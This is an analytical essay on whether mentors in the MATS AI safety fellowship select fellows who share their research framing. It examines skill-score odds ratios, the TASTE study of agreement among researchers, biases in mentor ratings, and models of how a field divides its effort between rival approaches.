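Mentors in different areas seemed to want different skills. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* grouped the empirical streams by subject and estimated how strongly each of five skill scores predicted whether a group's mentors would rank an applicant. Three groups had enough data to be informative. The table converts the estimates into odds ratios, so 3.2 means that an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher, and whose other scores were the same, had 3.2 times the odds of being ranked.

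| Skill score | Interpretability (8 streams) | Dangerous capability evaluations (11 streams) | AI control and oversight (13 streams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Interpretability mentors put by far the most weight on mathematics and on relevant research experience. Control and oversight mentors leaned toward software engineering and soft skills. Mathematics is a strong disadvantage in control and oversight according to the accompanying summary, but a slight advantage according to the table. These estimates are rough because each group's mentors ranked only 41 to 60 people, some of whom lacked a full set of scores.

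None of the five scores measures belief, so these differences probably reflect the demands of the projects. But applicants' skills may correlate with how they think about safety, so interpretability mentors who select for mathematics may also get more people who think safety requires a deep understanding of neural networks. The data don't show whether this happens, because MATS hasn't broken down applicants' views by their skills.

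The order in which individual streams ranked people is less informative. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite with the rankings of 25 streams that had each ranked at least five people. It uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Seven were negative, and eight were above 0.3.

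The variation in these correlations is almost exactly what chance alone would produce, though MATS takes it as a sign that streams differ substantially in how closely they follow the composite. Each stream ranked only 5 to 24 people, and correlations in such small groups vary a lot by chance. For two unrelated rankings of five people, the correlation typically differs from zero by 0.5. The 25 correlations average about 0.15 when weighted by list size. If every stream had that same underlying correlation with the composite, a standard measure of the spread between streams would be about 24, and the actual value is about 25.

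Mentors may have valued skill despite the low average. Everyone on a list had already beaten most of the other applicants, so they differed little in skill. The analysis also applied the empirical composite to every stream, including theory and policy streams whose mentors had no reason to care much about machine-learning engineering. An unusual order on one mentor's list is therefore no evidence that the mentor selected for belief.

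### The applicants' own choices

The final matching also uses applicants' rankings of streams, so the fellows' choices could contribute as much as the mentor's to a like-minded group. MATS reports where the 108 people who had accepted an offer ended up.

| Position of the stream on the fellow's own list | Fellows |
|---|---|
| First | 40 |
| Second | 21 |
| Third | 5 |
| Fourth or lower | 24 |
| Not on a list | 18 |

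Of the 108 fellows, 40 (37%) joined their first-choice stream and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. A summary elsewhere in the report gives the second figure as 73% because it leaves out the 18 fellows whose stream wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted one.

Of the 90 fellows with a usable list, 40 joined their first-choice stream, many more than would have by chance. Applicants who reached the mentor stage applied to between eight and nine streams each, judging by the 9,143 applications counted in MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*. If each fellow had ended up in one of eight or nine streams at random, about 10 or 11 would have joined their first choice. Some of the difference may arise because people prefer streams that suit their skills, and mentors notice the same fit.

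However, people can prefer a stream without agreeing with its framing, because they also choose streams for a mentor's reputation, the city or the chance of a job. The breadth of their applications suggests that many are flexible. Applicants applied to eight or nine streams and had initially picked an average of about 1.6 of the five broad tracks. The 24 fellows who accepted their fourth choice or lower were also flexible. Self-selection must have played some part in this round, but these figures can't show how much of it concerned ideas.

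### A test of mentor-specific matching

MATS already holds most of what it would need to find out whether mentors favor people who agree with them in particular. The 9,143 applications involve 46 streams, and for each one the data record whether the stream ranked the applicant, which happened 257 times. The missing information is what the mentors think. Before seeing any applications, each mentor could put the same risks in order and answer a few questions about what makes alignment hard and what kind of work would help. Applicants would answer the same questions. Each pair of applicant and mentor would then have its own agreement score, and an analyst could estimate

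log odds that mentor *m* ranks applicant *a* = *Aₐ* + *Mₘ* + *β* × agreementₐₘ + *δ* × skill matchₐₘ

*Aₐ* stands for everything that makes an applicant attractive to mentors in general, such as ability, and *Mₘ* for how selective the mentor is. A positive *β* would mean that mentors were more likely to rank people who agreed with them than equally suitable people who didn't. The comparison is possible because the same person applies to many mentors, much as several reviewers judged each manuscript in the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues. Skill match needs its own term because someone who has worked on a mentor's topic probably has useful experience and also shares the mentor's views. Graders who don't know the applicant's opinions could measure skill match with a short task on that topic.

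One round would probably be large enough to detect a moderate preference. Suppose that applicants sent half their applications to mentors they agreed with, and that mentors ignored agreement when ranking applicants. About 128 of the 257 rankings would then go to agreeing pairs, with a standard deviation of about 8. If mentors' preferences pushed the split to 60–40, the number would be about 154, more than three standard deviations higher. The real margin would be smaller, because one applicant's results at different streams aren't independent.

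An analyst could also use the same data to measure self-selection, by comparing how much applicants agree with the mentors they applied to and how much they agree with all the available mentors. The estimate of *β* would describe only people who applied both to mentors they agree with and to mentors they disagree with, because someone who applies only to like-minded mentors provides no comparison between the two.

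An experiment could go further by hiding applicants' answers about the risks and remedies from the mentors for a random half of applications. If agreement with the mentor predicted invitations to interview only when the mentor could see the answers, this would be strong evidence that mentors were responding to the opinions themselves. The experiment would work less well for the final lists, because mentors can ask applicants about their opinions in the interview.

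## Does shared research taste measure quality or agreement?

Nanda says he wants fellows who share his research taste, and MATS now tests the taste of empirical applicants before they choose streams. If experienced researchers mostly agree about which research is worth doing, a mentor who selects for taste is selecting for quality, and it hardly matters whose taste is the standard. The more experienced researchers disagree, the more such a mentor rewards applicants for sharing the mentor's own views.

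### How often researchers agree

The best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals as well as people can. To answer that, the researchers first had to find out how well people agree with each other.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's own fellowship. For each proposal, the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it, such as what research would help when a defense does well on benchmarks but fails against new attacks. Baig and colleagues added questions of their own and kept 45. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated filtering and rewriting reduced these to three per question, or 135 in all. One of the filters favored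 proposals that resembled the human ones.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. They came from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research center. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question. Working alone, they gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher) and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for scoring alone and four for discussion.

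Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion, so any rise in agreement can't come from one partner giving in to the other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Coin flips would give 50%, so before discussion one researcher's preference barely predicted another's. Discussion didn't help overall, and only the strongly confident judgments made after it clearly beat chance. Those made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

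For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They included pairs written for different questions and let each proposal appear in at most 10 pairs. That left 92 pairs, and one researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of them. Scores from researchers outside the discussion agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time. A more common measure, which requires a second researcher who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answers 60% of the time.

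The 77% describes the clearest cases. A mentor who has to choose between two decent proposals is probably closer to the 53%.

### Personal taste or noise?

A percentage of agreement is easier to interpret as a correlation. If two judges' scores follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, the chance that they put a random pair of proposals in the same order is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

An agreement of 53% then corresponds to an *r* of about 0.09, and 68% to about 0.54. If each score is the sum of a part that all the researchers share and a part specific to one researcher on one day, *r* is the shared fraction of the variance. That fraction is about a tenth for the first impressions and about half for the confident judgments after discussion. These figures are rough because the real scores took only five values. The formula doesn't apply to the 77%, because those pairs had unusually large gaps.

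The part of research taste that researchers don't share leads to like-minded selection only if it is stable. If a mentor would score the same proposals differently a week later, their differences from other researchers are noise, and selecting on them is closer to choosing mentees at random than to choosing like-minded ones. Distinguishing stable differences from noise would require the same researcher to score the same proposals again after forgetting the first scores.

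An AI model sorted 129 disagreements in the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6%, doubt about how far a proposal answered the question caused 5%, and the remaining 19% had other causes.

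At least 37% of the disagreements came from slips, gaps in knowledge or unclear writing, and more time would fix most of these. But 44% came from expectations and priorities, which are probably stable and make up much of a framing. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple first check of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave traces inside the model. The other researcher thought this lacked novelty. Neither had made a mistake, and each kept their original ranking.

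Personal taste may also be easy to imitate. When Baig and colleagues showed AI models some of a researcher's earlier scores, the models often based their predictions of the next scores on which techniques the researcher liked, although this improved accuracy for only some models. An applicant could similarly use a mentor's posts to predict what the mentor will like.

### Were the proposals too much alike?

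Agreement might be low mainly because the proposals were similar in quality, since even excellent judges would disagree if the differences were small. A model wrote all the proposals, three at a time in answer to the same question, and filters removed the weakest. The scores do bunch together, with 72% at 2 or 3 and only 2% at 5.

Agreement was higher when a researcher scored two proposals further apart. Among strongly confident judgments after discussion, agreement on proposals for the same question rose from 68% to 83% when the scores differed by at least two points, though only 18 comparisons met that condition. But similarity between proposals can't fully explain the disagreement. When researchers with weak or medium confidence scored proposals for different questions two or more points apart, agreement was still only 48% to 56%.

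The problem also does not seem limited to model-written text. In a separate comparison of the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones, agreement was also around 50%, although those researchers did not discuss their judgments or give confidence ratings.

The 53% still does not apply directly to admissions. A mentor may see 12 hours of an applicant's research and then interview them, which provides far more evidence than six minutes with a few hundred words. Applicants may also differ more than these proposals did. Most of the ten judges were closer in experience to fellows than to senior mentors, who might agree with one another either more or less often.

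### Agreement without accuracy

Even full agreement wouldn't prove that researchers recognize quality, because they could all make the same mistake. Testing their accuracy requires known answers. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. Experiments had already shown which idea in each pair worked better on a set of benchmarks. They asked 25 researchers who study language technology to predict the winners of 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair.

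The majority picked the winner in 22 of the 45, or 49%. Individual researchers still matched the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

The researchers did share a bias, as mathematically complex ideas often misled them. The pairs were difficult but not impossible to judge, since a language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 29 right. The sample is also small, and a majority vote with a true success rate of 60% would do this badly about one time in 12.

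Experts may judge research ideas better once they have seen results. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviews of ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing comparisons, heavy resource needs and poor generalization. Reviewers who had only the idea, as a mentor grading a proposal does, almost entirely overlooked these problems.

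People may find it easier to agree about arguments than about projects or conclusions, which is the premise of *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other areas where nobody can look up the answer, with ratings of how well each critique worked. In one example, four raters gave an objection to approval voting overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1. In another, three raters gave one objection to a philosophical argument 0.05 or less and a different objection to the same argument 0.95 or more.

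Two examples are too few to establish a rate of agreement, and the raters were a handful of collaborators who discussed large differences in their ratings. But if the premise holds, a mentor who grades the quality of an applicant's objections, as Hubinger's essay question allows, will rely less on whether the applicant thinks like them than a mentor who grades the choice of project.

### The taste test at MATS

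MATS's test of research taste asks applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. The figures below, from MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, cover 393 people who took the test in summer 2026.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
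| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The taste test's AUC for being ranked was 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694), about the same as the composite score's 0.624 among the same people. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so among applicants who had passed central review, the taste test measured something other than the skills in the composite.

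Scores on the MATS work test might reflect good judgment or resemblance to whoever designed the grading. The test's two parts correlate at 0.64, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, so the scores aren't just noise. But a grader who always rewards the same style would also produce consistent scores.

The link with mentors' choices doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because streams that asked for the test presumably looked at the results. If mentors ranked people partly because they had scored well, the AUC would be above 0.5 even for a useless test. The results for the 24 flagged applicants fit this explanation. Their average score was as high as the top group's, but mentors ranked only three of them, probably because the mentors knew about the flag.

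Those 24 also raise a doubt about what the test rewards. If their answers came largely from AI tools, AI could earn top marks for research taste. Yet a few months later, most of the models in TASTE did no better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers preferred. One possible explanation is that the test rewards careful, well-organized evaluation, which is a different skill from picking the projects that experienced researchers would pick.

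### Do selected traits predict good research?

Fellows' later performance could in principle show whether mentors selected for quality. MATS has mentors' ratings of fellows from earlier rounds. It reports that application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in these ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026, which had 57, 67 and 55 fellows.

Even those modest figures are too high, because MATS measured the fit on the same fellows it used to estimate the model. The models for the two later cohorts used at least seven features. On average, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 11% of the variance among 67 people and 13% among 55.

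Scores on a standard coding test were especially poor predictors of mentors' later ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores predicted admission in all three cohorts, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.78, but their correlations with the ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concludes that the test selects for something that doesn't carry over into the program.

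That may be right, but the data can't show that coding ability is useless, because only admitted applicants have ratings. Suppose a test score correlates at 0.4 with performance across all applicants, and a program admits the top 5.7% on that score alone. Among those admitted, the correlation would be only about 0.16, since they all scored high. When a program also considers other qualities, the correlation can even turn negative, because someone admitted with a weak coding score has probably impressed the selectors in another way, perhaps with strong motivation. Coding scores did correlate negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment in every cohort (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

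Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar problem in American MD-PhD programs, which train doctors to do research. In their data on 4,659 survey respondents, no measure from the applications predicted performance in the program or later research effort, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. They too could study only people who had been admitted.

### Why mentors' ratings can't settle it

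A deeper problem with these ratings, which more data wouldn't remove, is that the mentor who chose a fellow usually also rates that fellow. In *Bias in Performance Ratings*, 210 people each chose one of two candidates for a sales job and later rated someone's performance. They overrated the person they had chosen but didn't underrate the one they had rejected. In *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2016) also found that managers favored employees they had hired over those they had explicitly rejected.

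If mentors overrated all their chosen fellows by the same amount, the average rating would rise but the fellows' ranking would stay the same. The bias would distort comparisons between fellows if mentors felt more committed to some choices than to others, for example to a first choice who shared their outlook.

Agreement can also enter the ratings directly, through the score for mission alignment. Suppose two fellows do equally good work and both get 8 each for domain skill, research execution and knowledge of AI safety. If the mentor gives one 9 for mission alignment and the other 5, their averages are 8.25 and 7.25. MATS counts fellows at 8 or above as high quality, so only the first would qualify.

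Dropping mission alignment from the average might not help, because the four ratings tend to rise and fall together. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, one general factor explains 60% to 69% of the variance in the ratings, depending on the cohort. If all four correlate equally at *r*, that factor's share is (1 + 3*r*)/4, so *r* would be roughly 0.5 to 0.6. MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that one overall impression influences every rating. It could equally be that fellows who are good at one thing tend to be good at the others, since the ratings would look the same either way.

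Data on referees from the winter 2026 cohort are ambiguous in the same way. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization got slightly better ratings than the rest, while those with a referee from academic AI or machine learning got worse ones, averaging 7.18 compared with 7.67. Fellows from inside the field may have done better research, or mentors may have given higher ratings to fellows who already thought like them.

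### Measures that don't depend on the mentor

MATS also has reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that those grades correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts) and hardly at all with whether the fellow later published. The low correlations with mentors' ratings could mean that the plans and the ratings capture different strengths, or that reviewers and mentors have different tastes.

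Publications depend partly on peer reviewers, who may not know the mentor's framing. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that models using application features predicted which fellows would publish, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. A record of earlier publications contributed most in the two latest cohorts. MATS again tested each model on the fellows it was built from, and the intervals around the AUCs are wide (0.54 to 0.94 in one cohort). The mentor also influences the project and may be a coauthor, so publication isn't fully independent of the mentor either.

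A third measure is a five-hour engineering test set by the megastream, which Anthropic and OpenAI run together. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 (interval −0.17 to 0.26) between MATS's composite and scores on this test among the 87 applicants who completed it. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, and the test measures engineering ability before the program rather than research done in it.

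A better check would have researchers from several agendas grade fellows' finished work without knowing who the mentors were. If fellows who agreed with their mentors did better only in their own mentors' ratings, the advantage would look like favoritism.

Programs could also test taste against experimental results, as Wen and colleagues did, by asking applicants to predict experiments whose results aren't yet public. Someone who is right 60% of the time would need about 100 pairs to score two standard deviations above chance, which would take 15 hours at the experts' pace of nine minutes per pair. The test would also cover only one of the two main sources of disagreement in TASTE, expectations about what will work. Experiments can't determine how much weight to give importance relative to tractability or novelty, so a mentor who selects on that part of taste is largely selecting for agreement.

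## What does like-minded selection do to the range of ideas?

When a mentor chooses fellows who agree with them, the range of ideas in that mentor's stream narrows. The effect on the whole program depends on how much its mentors disagree with one another.

### Within a stream and across a program

Suppose applicants split evenly between framings A and B, and each mentor fills 90% of their places with like-minded fellows. If half the mentors hold A, fellows who hold A get 90% of the places in half the streams and 10% in the rest, so the cohort is still 50% A. But the chance that two fellows in the same stream hold different framings is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, compared with about 50% if mentors ignored framing.

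If 80% of the mentors hold A, the cohort becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% A, even though the applicants were evenly split. The table compares this result with those for weaker preferences.

| Mentors who hold A | Like-minded share of each mentor's fellows | Cohort that holds A | Chance that two fellows in one stream differ | Chance that two fellows from the whole cohort differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
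| 50% | 50% (no preference) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% (no preference) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 56% | 48% | 49% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 18% | 38% |

A majority view among mentors shifts the cohort toward that view only if mentors also favor applicants who agree with them. When they do, and the applicant pool is evenly split, the view's margin above 50% among fellows equals its margin among mentors multiplied by the homophily index. At an index of 0.8, a view held by 80% of mentors (30 points above half) is held by 74% of fellows (24 points above).

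Streams are so small that a mentor with a strong preference for like-minded fellows would often have no dissenter. According to MATS, the median fellow in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two others. In a stream of three, the chance that at least one fellow rejects the mentor's framing is 88% if the mentor ignores framing when choosing fellows, and 27% if each fellow chosen has a 90% chance of sharing it. In summer 2024, the median fellow shared a mentor with only one other, and for a stream of two the chances are 75% and 19%.

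Losing variety across the program also raises the chance that every agenda fails. Suppose a program has 20 agendas, each resting on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. An agenda has a 20% chance of success if its assumption is true and none if it is false. If the 20 assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 88%. If all 20 agendas rest on the same assumption, the chance is 49%, and adding more agendas can never raise it above 50%. A program could have separate streams for interpretability, control and evaluations and still have this problem, if they all depend on the same belief about how AI will develop.

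### Who chooses the mentors

If mentors favor applicants who agree with them, the range of views among mentors largely determines the range among fellows, so whoever chooses the mentors strongly influences the program's range of ideas. For winter 2024–25, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows when the program had room for about 80. MATS describes its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which MATS selects advisors, advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects.

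MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and ended up with the 12 who were available. They came from nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, and only one on agent foundations.

The advisors mostly rated people in their own areas, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more. To add variety, it also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7, partly because it suspected its sample of advisors might be biased. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings.

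Averaging ratings favors people whom nobody objects to. A prospective mentor with four 7s gets in, while one with two 9s and two 4s averages 6.5 and depends on MATS's discretion. Someone with a divisive framing could easily get the second set of ratings. The 5-to-7 band therefore matters a great deal for unorthodox mentors, but MATS did not report how many people it accepted from that band.

Mentor acceptance rates differ widely between some research tracks. The rates below are MATS's counts of accepted mentors divided by its counts of applicants.

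| Track | Prospective mentors | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency (including agent foundations) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Half the advisors worked on interpretability, yet interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate. This is evidence against advisors simply favoring their own topic. They may have judged work they knew well more harshly, as the medical evaluators did in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, or MATS may have had more interpretability applicants than it wanted. But the figures only compare topics, so they can't show whether advisors favored people who shared their framing.

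Some advisors also choose fellows. MATS had kept advisors' names private to encourage honest ratings, but a reader objected that totals by field gave outsiders too little information to check the chain of selection. In a comment on its account, MATS then named ten of the twelve advisors, including Nanda and Sharkey, and five it had added for summer 2025, when 115 prospective mentors applied. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, so nobody's rating of themselves counted. Still, an advisor who is also a mentor can affect the program's range of framings both by choosing fellows and by helping to choose the other mentors.

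In a discussion of its summer 2023 program, MATS described itself as principally a program for prosaic alignment, which means making AI systems built with roughly today's methods safe. It backed more speculative agendas for their "exploration value" and to hedge its bets, but it does not aim to give all agendas equal shares. A tilt among its mentors may therefore reflect a considered judgment about which research is most valuable, and a fair critic would have to dispute that judgment rather than just point to the tilt.

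### Does the effect grow from year to year?

If a program accepts A-holders at twice the rate of B-holders, a pool that is half A produces a cohort that is 67% A. If each later pool has the same mix as the cohort before it, the next two cohorts will be 80% and 89% A, because each round doubles the ratio of A-holders to B-holders.

This compounding requires each new pool to mirror the last cohort. If recruitment from outside keeps the pool at half A, every cohort will be 67% A. If half of each pool mirrors the last cohort and the other half comes from an evenly split outside population, A's share of each cohort settles at about 78%.

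MATS's recruitment has probably fallen between these extremes. In 2023, MATS wrote that it advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety chat groups, courses, job boards and forums, and that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. It had also begun to advertise more widely, on Twitter and on a popular AI safety YouTube channel. Nobody has tracked applicants' framings over several rounds, so the share of applicants influenced by earlier cohorts is unknown.

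The effect could also compound if fellows become mentors, but a preference for like-minded fellows isn't enough to cause this. Take the program in which 80% of mentors hold A and the cohort is 74% A. If those fellows became the next mentors and applicants were still evenly split, the next cohort would be only 69% A, because one in ten of each mentor's fellows disagrees with the mentor, which slowly moves the mix back toward half. A modest preference for A-holders in choosing mentors could outweigh this correction. If their odds of becoming mentors are twice as high, fellows who are 74% A produce mentors who are 85% A.

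Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, describes the same danger in university hiring. A Copernican on a hiring committee is unlikely to choose a Ptolemaic, so one appointment can influence many later ones. He adds that switching methods takes researchers time and money, so it is easiest to influence how a field divides its effort during training and hiring. Fellowships operate at this stage.

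In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a general theory called the attraction-selection-attrition model. According to *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008), the model holds that organizations attract people who resemble their members, select the most similar, and lose those who don't fit, so their members become more psychologically alike over time. A fellowship has counterparts to all three processes. A stream's description attracts some people, its mentor selects among them, and fellows without the mentor's endorsement don't get an extension.

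However, Schneider's theory is mainly about personality and interests, and the evidence for it is uneven. *Do People Make the Place?* tested attraction by asking people to choose between job offers from two organizations. It found only weak support, since the two groups differed in their need for achievement but not in any other need it measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between personality similarity and who left. Neither study concerned beliefs about a research problem, which may matter more to a researcher than a colleague's temperament does. Jackson and Chung also report that diversity at work can increase conflict and turnover, though studies also associate it with more innovation and better strategic decisions.

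### What newcomers can teach

Established researchers may also learn less from newcomers who already agree with them. March (1991) explored this in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* by simulating an organization of 50 people. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1, and for each fact a person believes 1, −1 or nothing. The organization has a code, a set of official beliefs that starts out empty.

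In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs with a fixed probability, which represents how quickly the organization socializes them. The code moves toward the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. On average, the code ends up more accurate when people adopt its beliefs slowly, because it changes only in response to people whose beliefs differ from its own.

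March then replaced some members in each period with recruits whose beliefs were random. When socialization was fast, moderate turnover made the code more accurate, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. March explains that the gains "come from their diversity". In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of changing in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose and then fell to chance, but with 10% turnover the code remained moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the simulation, also found that low turnover helped by offsetting fast socialization.

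March assumed that the code had no influence on who the recruits were, and noted that turnover would be a much less effective source of new ideas if recruits were chosen to be closer to the code. A mentor who takes only like-minded fellows chooses them this way, so turnover may bring in fewer new ideas even in a fellowship that replaces most of its fellows several times a year.

The simulation also makes learning from dissenters much easier than it is in alignment research. Its code automatically moves toward the beliefs of the people who are more often right. Mentors can't tell who is more often right about AI systems that don't exist yet, so a fellow's correct objection may convince nobody, and a bad one may waste a month of everyone's time. March's result suggests that variety is valuable where people can eventually recognize a better answer, but it provides little evidence about other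 settings.

Dissent can also be bad for the dissenter. In March's mixed organizations, slow learners produced most of the gains from variety, but fast learners received most of them because they quickly adopted changes to the code. A fellow who keeps resisting a mentor's framing may likewise improve the mentor's thinking and get little in return, especially if the mentor decides whether to extend the fellowship.

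### Dividing effort between rival approaches

A field could have good reason to support an approach that all its members consider inferior. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to discover the structure of an important molecule by one of two methods. Everyone agrees that method 1 is more promising, so every rational chemist chooses it. If only method 2 would have worked, they never find the structure.

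In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* workers is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* is how quickly it responds to effort. With *N* researchers in total, the best number to assign to method 1 is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers, *k* is 0.05, and method 1 has at most a 60% chance of success and method 2 at most 30%. The formula assigns 57 people to method 1 and 43 to method 2, for an 83% chance that one of them succeeds. Putting all 100 on method 1 gives just under 60%, because the last few dozen people add almost nothing. With only ten researchers, all of them should use method 1. A young field with few people may therefore do best to concentrate on its best idea at first and spread out once it has grown.

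Ambition can produce a similar split without anyone planning it. If the chemists care only about winning a prize, some will move to the less crowded method to improve their own chances. With the figures above, they end up split 72 to 28, and the chance of success is 81%.

Kitcher assumes that everyone knows each method's chance of success, that only one method can succeed, and that people recognize a correct answer. Viola adds that real researchers can't move freely between methods, and that funders influence their choices. The model's assumptions fit alignment research badly. If mentors disagree about whether an agenda has a 60% or a 5% chance of helping, they can't use the formula to decide how to divide their fellows. But Kitcher's central point is that additional people eventually add more to a neglected approach than to a crowded one, and this requires only diminishing returns and some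 real chance that the neglected approach works.

Kitcher also distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. A community mainly needs some people to work on each approach, and they don't all have to think it is the best one. An interpretability stream could therefore include a fellow who thinks another agenda is more promising but sees that interpretability needs more people. A mentor who requires fellows to believe interpretability is the best approach excludes that person without adding to the range of approaches being pursued.

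In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known argument for mixing different thinkers. They modeled groups of problem solvers with different search methods and found that, under certain conditions, a randomly drawn group outperformed a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tended to get stuck on the same answers. One condition is that for any answer short of the best, someone in the pool can find an improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that their theorem has little mathematical content and doesn't support the claims people base on it about real groups.

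Even without her objection, the result would only weakly support mixing framings, because Hong and Page's solvers search in different ways but agree on how good each answer is. Someone who thinks alignment needs new mathematics and someone who trusts experiments on current models may disagree about whether a result is an improvement. They can still correct each other's mistakes in a proof or an experiment, and the model fits that case better.

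### What committed teams can do

A stream need not contain a mix of approaches, because some approaches make little progress until enough people work on them. In another version of his model, Kitcher assumes that a method's returns grow slowly until it has a critical mass of workers, then rise quickly. A lone chemist who switches to the neglected method achieves nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory can solve this problem if its director can move the whole group at once. He calls this "local autocracy", and it can make the field more flexible. A stream whose mentor and fellows all pursue a neglected idea could do the same, although Kitcher's argument requires only that they work on the idea together.

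Commitment also keeps an idea alive when the evidence seems to be against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology, even if it was unreasonable of them. He is also grateful that Joseph Priestley and a few other chemists gave every chance to phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly released. Drift turned out to be right and phlogiston wrong, and one should expect roughly this mix of results from supporting stubborn minorities. Karl Popper, who made criticism central to science, also saw a use for stubbornness. As Viola quotes him, "If we give in to criticism too easily", we never discover where our theories are strong.

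But stubborn groups have to hear from one another eventually. In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who test whichever theory they currently find most promising and share their results. When information spreads widely, a run of misleading data can make everyone abandon the better theory. He found that giving individuals less information or starting them with extreme beliefs can prevent this. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he warns against doing both, because together they make the disagreement "too stable" and the scientists never converge on the better theory.

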